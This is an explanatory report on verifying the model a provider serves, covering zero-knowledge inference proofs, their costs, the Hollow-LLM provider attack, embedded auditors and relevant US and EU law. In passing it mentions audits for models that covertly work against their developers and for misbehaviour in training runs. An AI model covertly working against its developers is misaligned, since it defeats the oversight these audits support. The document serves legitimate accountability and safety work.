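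For exponentials, the provider and verifier share a public table of inputs and rounded outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. It does this without revealing which pairs they were. Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the provider used 4, 4 and 9. It commits to how often it used each entry (0, 2 and 1 times). The verifier then picks a random β, say 1, and the proof shows that two sums are equal:

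1/(1+4) + 1/(1+4) + 1/(1+9) = 0/(1+1) + 2/(1+4) + 1/(1+9) = 0.5

If the provider had used a 5, which isn't in the table, the two sums would be equal for only a few values of β.

A lookup table doubles in size with every extra bit of input. A 16-bit input needs 65,536 entries, and a 32-bit input needs more than four billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting large inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits, each with its own small table. This works well for exponentials because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, so the provider can look up the pieces separately and multiply the results.

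Softmax is harder because each output depends on a whole list of scores. It turns the list into positive numbers that add up to one, and a language model uses it in every layer to set how much attention each earlier token gets. Qu and colleagues calculate that a table covering every possible list of 32 scores, at 16 bits each, would need 2⁵¹² entries.

Sun and colleagues avoid this by having the provider subtract a constant from every score so that the exponentials of the resulting scores add up to one. The logprobs in the breakfast example are scores of this kind, because the exponentials of −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303 are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to one. The constant is difficult to verify directly, so the proof checks each exponential with lookups and then checks their sum.

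The conversion to fixed point reduces accuracy only slightly. Researchers measure the loss by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In zkLLM, Llama 2 13B's perplexity rose from 6.520 to 6.528. In zkGPT, the perplexity of GPT-2, a small model, rose from 29.3 to 29.5 on one set of texts and from 41.3 to 41.7 on another.

However, the proof covers only the fixed-point version of the model. If the provider serves the ordinary floating-point version, some answers will differ where two tokens are almost tied, and the provider won't be able to prove those answers. It therefore has to serve the fixed-point version. Fixed-point addition gives the same result in any order, so this also removes the rounding differences that complicate recomputation.

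### What each system has proved

The published timings cover very different amounts of work.

| System | What the figures cover | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of Llama 2 13B over 2,048 tokens | A100 GPU | 803 s | 188 KB | 3.95 s |
| zkLLM | One pass of GPT-2 | A100 GPU | 15.8 s | 126 KB | 0.54 s |
| zkGPT | One pass of GPT-2 | CPU, 32 threads | 21.8 s | 101 KB | 0.35 s |
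| ZKTorch | Llama 2 7B, per token | One server | 2,646 s | — | — |
| ZK-DeepSeek | One matrix multiplication from DeepSeek-V3, for 24 tokens | Desktop CPU | 204,138 s | 32–36 KB | 0.32 s |
| NanoZK | One transformer block of width 128 | Server CPU | 94 s | About 6 KB | About 1.8 s |

zkLLM has the strongest result in the table, a proof of a complete pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Its proving time grew more slowly than the model. In the OPT family, a model about 100 times larger took only about ten times as long (713 seconds instead of 74).

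Both GPT-2 timings come from Qu and colleagues. zkGPT was slightly slower than zkLLM, but it ran on a processor with about a thirtieth of the computing power of zkLLM's GPU. An older system, ZKML, took 4,026 seconds on as many CPU threads as zkGPT. The timings probably cover a short text, since Qu and colleagues describe attention over 32 positions, and zkLLM took 74 seconds on a model of similar size with 2,048 tokens.

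Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) built ZKTorch, a more general tool that automatically converts many kinds of model into proofs. It covered every model in a standard industry test suite for small devices. They estimate that general-purpose proof systems could take hundreds of hours to prove one inference of Llama 2 7B. The table's figure of 44 minutes per token for ZKTorch comes from Karvonen and colleagues.

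Yunxiao Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, calls ZK-DeepSeek a fully verifiable version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. But Wang measured separate components, not a full pass. The slowest, a single matrix multiplication, took 57 hours. The integer version of the model takes up 2.5 terabytes, while the original takes up 680 gigabytes.

The part of the proof that concerns the weights took about 95% of those 57 hours, and Wang says later multiplications can reuse it. Reuse would save a great deal of time, but that part also contains the random number used in the check. A provider that knows the number in advance can choose errors that cancel, as in the example with r = (2, 3), so reuse could make the check unsafe unless the design prevents this.

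*NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so many machines can work at once. The largest complete block tested had a width of 128, while GPT-2 has 12 blocks of width 768. Its estimate of about 14 minutes to prove all of GPT-2 is a projection to GPU hardware that the tests didn't use.

The newer *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (July 2026) uses GKR, a protocol that applies sumcheck layer by layer and is also the basis of zkGPT.

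### Does a 2,000-token answer take weeks?

Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate from Ong and colleagues that zkLLM would need about 23 days of commitment and 18 days of proving for an answer of 2,000 tokens. These figures come from multiplying 986 seconds of commitment and 803 seconds of proving by 2,000, but neither time should be multiplied by the number of tokens.

The provider commits to the weights once and reuses that commitment for later answers, so the commitment should take 16 minutes rather than 23 days. The provider can prove the finished text in a single pass, just as a verifier can recompute it in one. Gong and colleagues describe this arrangement, with one proof for each complete exchange. If the prompt and answer fit within 2,048 tokens, proving the pass takes 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The provider would also have to prove that it chose each token correctly from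 the model's probabilities, which adds some work.

ZKTorch's published figure is per token, so multiplying it makes more sense and gives 61 days for 2,000 tokens. This still assumes a separate proof for every token, and a single proof of the whole text might take much less time.

Even at the corrected figure, proving is far too slow for a chat. The pass itself needs about 53 trillion arithmetic operations (two per weight per token), which an A100 running at half its peak speed would finish in about a third of a second. Proving therefore takes over 2,000 times as long as the pass.

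The provider can instead answer immediately and prove only the answers that an auditor selects later. If a provider falsified 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would probably expose it. Proving 300 answers from a 13-billion-parameter model with zkLLM would take one GPU 67 hours. A large company could easily afford that, but its flagship models may be many times larger than any in these tests.

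### A valid proof from a hollow model

A proof of inference shows that weights matching the provider's commitment produced the answer. The provider alone chose what to commit to, so those weights may not be the ones the customer expects.

Gong and colleagues describe the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a dishonest provider publishes the architecture of a large model but fills it with weights that make most of the structure do nothing useful. The large model therefore gives exactly the same answers as a much smaller one. The provider answers customers with the small model and produces a valid proof for the large one when an auditor asks.

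To test this, the researchers disguised a 6-layer model as one with 12 layers and twice the width. The verifier accepted the proofs, which took about as long to produce as those for a genuine model of the larger size, even though the genuine model took 3.1 times as long to generate each token. The cryptography worked as designed, but it guarantees only that the equations hold and doesn't show that the provider did as much computation as the architecture suggests.

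The conference committee that accepted the paper questioned why a provider would use a hollow model, since customers tend to judge a model by its answers and a hollow model's answers are only as good as the small model's. That is a reasonable objection to the disguise, but a provider could exploit the same gap more simply by publishing excellent test results for one model and committing to a cheaper or less carefully trained model with the same architecture. Its proofs would all be valid even though the test results came from a different model.

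Checking that the weights aren't mostly zero wouldn't solve the problem. Gong and colleagues point out that it would add a lot of computation and that an attacker could probably design weights that pass. The better solution is to link the commitment to weights that someone has evaluated. This can happen in three ways:

- If the model is open, anyone can compute the commitment from the public weights. The provider has to publish how it converted them to fixed point and any random value it mixed in.
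- If the model is closed, an evaluator with access to the weights can compute the commitment and publish it with the test results.
- An evaluator without access can ask for a proof with every answer in a test. The score then belongs to the committed weights, whatever they are, and a hollow model would get the small model's score.

Gong and colleagues exclude services with public or independently referenced weights from their attack. But for open models, recomputing answers takes so much less computation than proving them that few verifiers would need a proof. Proofs are most useful for closed models, where the link to an evaluation is also hardest to establish.

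### Including the random draw and the system prompt

The provider can include the random seed and the temperature in the statement it proves. The proof then covers the sampling of each token as well as the model's probabilities.

If the provider could choose the seed after reading the prompt, it could try seeds until the model gave the answer it wanted. To get "porridge", which has a probability of 10%, it would need ten tries on average. Gong and colleagues assume a public seed that the provider has committed to. A safer version would combine a secret number that the provider commits to in advance with a random number from the customer, so that neither side controls the seed.

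A proof of inference can include a hidden system prompt as a secret input. NanoZK lets a provider commit to the model's input and prove the computation without showing the input to the auditor. A provider could extend this by publishing a commitment to its system prompt and proving that the model read exactly that prompt, followed by the customer's message. The customer would learn that the provider hadn't added any other instructions. Two customers could compare commitments to see whether they had the same prompt, and one customer could compare them over time to see whether the prompt had changed.

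Outsiders would not learn what the prompt says. An auditor who has read it could confirm that it matches the published commitment, and if the provider later released the text, anyone could check it. The provider should mix a secret random value into the commitment so that outsiders can't uncover a short prompt by testing guesses until one matches.

The proof can cover notes from memory, search results and tool descriptions in the same way. It would show that the committed text was part of the model's input, but not that a search result was accurate or that a note belonged to the right user.

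### What a proof leaves open

A proof of the model alone doesn't cover the router, the safety classifiers or any filter on the finished answer. If each model has its own commitment, the customer can tell which one answered, and the proof is much better evidence than the "model" field in an API reply. But the customer can't tell whether the router followed its published rules unless the provider also proves the routing step. If a filter edits the answer, the proof no longer matches the text the customer received.

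A proof alone also doesn't ensure that customers are treated equally. A provider could give different customers different commitments, so all of them need to see the same public list, as with attested software. It could also refuse to prove the answers it falsified. Qu and colleagues suggest that regulators query services anonymously and penalize providers that fail to produce a valid proof.

An inference proof does not show how the provider trained the weights. Sun and colleagues thought in 2024 that proving the training of a large language model might be impractical. Liao and colleagues have since proved LoRA fine-tuning on models of up to 13 billion parameters, covering each step of the calculation that updates the weights LoRA adds. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) addresses proofs of training for language models more generally. Even a complete proof of training would not show whether the training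 data was good.

None of these systems improves the customer's privacy, because the provider still reads the prompt and the proof hides information only from whoever checks it. Attested hardware can hide the conversation from the provider, with a tiny fraction of the computational overhead.

These proofs still require some trust in the mathematics and the software. ZKTorch's commitments rely on a secret number that a group of participants creates together and that nobody may know afterwards. One honest participant is enough to keep it secret, but if all of them colluded, they could forge proofs. zkLLM, NanoZK and ZK-DeepSeek avoid this kind of setup. A large quantum computer could break NanoZK by solving the mathematical problem it depends on. Chen and colleagues add that the translation of the model into equations must also be correct, since a mistake could let a false answer pass with a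 valid proof.

Gong and colleagues knew of no company that sold real-time proofs of language-model inference when they published their paper in 2026.

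## Auditors with inside access and legal duties to disclose

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can tie an answer to particular weights. For a closed model, someone with access to the provider's systems still has to confirm that those weights produced the published test results.

An auditor with such access can also read records that customers never see. Deployment records list the files each server loaded and when. Routing rules show which requests go to a weaker model, and the prompt history contains every version of the system prompt with its dates. Experiment assignments show why two accounts got different versions, a difference that an outsider could easily mistake for discrimination.

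Inside access helps most with detecting rare changes. An outsider would have had to send about 10,000 typical requests for a 95% chance of triggering Fable 5's original hidden safeguard once, and probably wouldn't have noticed it. An insider could have found the setting in the configuration files.

### The tested model and the released one

In April 2025, Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered a variant tuned for conversation, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which had different weights from the model developers could download. Some developers noticed that the variant wrote longer answers and used far more emojis than the released model.

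Meta had partly disclosed this, since its announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version". LMArena said in response that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and ranked the released version, which came 32nd. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants and that this one also performed well on LMArena. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained its models on test questions.

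Meta explained why the variant existed, but not why it used the variant's score to promote a different model. LMArena could run its own test of the released model because the weights were public. For a closed model, it would have had to trust the developer's API.

Safety tests can also examine a different model from the one customers use. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that assessors of o3 got both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Testing the final candidate is much better than testing only early checkpoints, but customers still can't tell whether the servers run the same weights.

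### Tracing real requests to the evaluated weights

An inside auditor could check this by combining hashes, random sampling and recomputation:

1. When evaluators finish testing a model, the auditor computes a hash of its weights, and separate hashes of the system prompt, decoding settings, routing rules and safety classifiers. The developer prints the weights' hash in its safety report.
2. Each server records the hashes of the files it loads. For every request, the provider logs the model name the customer chose, the server, the prompt version and any experiment the account was in.
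3. Every day, the provider gives the auditor a root hash of the log, so that it can't rewrite entries later without the auditor noticing.
4. The auditor counts how many requests each combination of weights, prompt and settings answered under each model name.
5. The auditor draws some requests at random, after receiving the root hash, and traces each one from the model name through the router to the server.
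6. The auditor runs each drawn answer through the evaluated weights in a single pass to check that they could have produced it.
7. Volunteers save the ID numbers of their own requests, and the auditor checks that the log includes them.

Suppose a provider answered 10 million requests under one name in a week. The evaluated weights handled 9.7 million, a disclosed fallback model handled 290,000, and a configuration nobody had evaluated handled 10,000. The count in step 4 would reveal those 10,000 requests, whereas a random sample of 300 requests would have only a 26% chance of including any of them.

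The random draw tests whether the log's entries are true. If the log names the evaluated weights but a cheaper model wrote the answers, the recomputation should reveal the substitution. If all 300 answers match, and the check is reliable, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are false. The volunteers' ID numbers guard against the provider leaving requests out of the log.

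A quantized copy's hash won't match the hash of the evaluated weights, so the auditor would need to repeat the conversion and check whether it produces the same file the provider serves. A match would show that the served weights came from the evaluated ones, but someone would still have to test whether quantization had made the model worse.

Programs built around a model need hashes too. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warns that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent.

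To protect users' privacy, the auditor could recompute the answers on the provider's machines and take away only the scores, preferably using attested hardware so that the provider can't alter the check.

### Who has inside access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside auditors inside the leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

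Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access" to its systems. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, as IT之家 reported.

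OpenAI followed on November 16, announcing agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table describes all five arrangements, using details from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and the evaluators' announcements.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Relevant access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools similar to those of the company's risk teams |
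| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and past test transcripts |

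None of these stated subjects includes checking which model customers receive. OpenAI's initial assessments concern models "during training and internal use". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its earlier pilot with four companies, which also dealt with AI agents used inside the companies. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest, because its tools may let it look up deployment records if it decides to.

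The OpenAI pilots are also short. Apollo's team of six has four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so the public would learn if OpenAI refused a request for deployment logs.

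Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to internal messages could also help auditors check a hosted service, since engineers may discuss an improvised fix there before anyone formally records it.

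### What the auditors may publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures among these categories. Anthropic decides what falls into a category, but METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

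These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

Better access has not always led to more public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, a broader right than the one it had described in October.

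OpenAI can likewise ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In the principles it set out in September, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

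An audit of the served model should be possible under Anthropic's October terms, because a count of requests by hash reveals neither the architecture nor any customer's data. Transluce could have more difficulty auditing OpenAI, because its agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. That might prevent it from publicly reporting that OpenAI had served an unreleased variant under a public name, though the full findings would still go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

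### Changelogs, pinned versions and retirement notices

Most customers have to rely on what providers promise voluntarily.

| Promise | What the customer gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog | A dated account of changes | The provider may leave changes out |
| Pinned version | The same weights until retirement | The router, classifiers and hidden prompt can change |
| Retirement notice | Time to test a replacement | The notice may be too short |

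Pinning is the most useful of these to a developer because it prevents some changes instead of reporting them. It is also the easiest to check from outside, for example by tracking logprobs hourly. A changelog can cover a whole chat product, where users usually can't pin anything, but nobody outside the provider can tell whether the changelog is complete.

The notice providers give before retiring a model varies. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

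In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Its main reasons concerned users, research and the possible welfare of the models. Stored weights would also let an inside auditor recompute a disputed answer years later, if the provider had kept the conversation and settings too.

### What the law requires

These promises can have legal force because breaking one may mislead customers. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Billing for one model while serving a cheaper one would fit this description well. A changed system prompt is harder to challenge if the provider never promised to keep it the same.

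The FTC has applied this law to false claims about AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although a test on general text found 53% accuracy. The case concerned a product's accuracy, so it didn't address whether changing a model without telling users is deceptive.

Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company can change a consumer's service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra and the company informs them clearly. If the change has more than a minor negative effect, the company must give notice in advance, and the consumer can cancel within 30 days. The right to cancel doesn't apply if the consumer can keep the unchanged version at no extra cost, which gives providers a reason to offer pinned versions. Businesses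 that buy API access don't have these rights.

The EU AI Act mostly requires disclosure to regulators and business customers. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including test results, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers must also give information to companies that build products on the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that its provider trains further is still the same model, so an update may not count as a new model, but the documentation has to reflect it. Ordinary users have no right to see these documents.

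The Act also gives the Commission the strongest inspection powers of these laws. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could plausibly use these powers to compare an evaluated model with the one in service.

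US procurement rules protect federal agencies as customers. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. It lets vendors show openness about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance, M-26-04, tells agencies to obtain basic documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy. An earlier memo, M-25-22, tells them to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components. Agencies can enforce these terms through their contracts, but the public gets no right to the information.

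California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that published risk results for one model and served another could break this rule, but an undisclosed switch to lower numerical precision probably wouldn't. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the act and the EU's code of practice. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

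California's other law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and to do so again after a substantial modification. A substantial modification is any update that materially changes a system's function or performance, including through fine-tuning. This definition covers many of the changes customers care about, but the developer has to describe only the training data.

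No regulator appears to have penalized a provider under any of these laws for serving a different model from the one it named. Outsiders can rarely prove that a provider did so, and the laws that give regulators inside access are new.

### The case against wider disclosure

Security is the most serious objection, as it is for system prompts, because attackers could exploit details such as a classifier's threshold. Trade secrets are another concern, since routing rules and precision settings show how a company keeps its costs down. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Notice requirements could also delay repairs. OpenAI began rolling back its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, and a 30-day notice period would have left users with the faulty model for longer.

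Providers can meet most of these concerns by publishing less detail. A dated notice that a safety classifier changed doesn't reveal the threshold, and a new hash shows that the weights changed without revealing how. Providers could announce urgent repairs afterwards. California's frontier law already allows companies to redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents, if they describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Auditors with inside access could examine whatever the public version omits.

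One weakness of relying on auditors is that their judgments can be opaque. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on such judgments, and that AI companies make few claims about loss-of-control risk that anyone could cleanly verify. The identity of a served model is easier to verify. An auditor can publish the hashes, the number of requests handled under each hash and the number of answers that failed recomputation, and readers can judge most of that evidence without seeing the weights or anyone's conversations.
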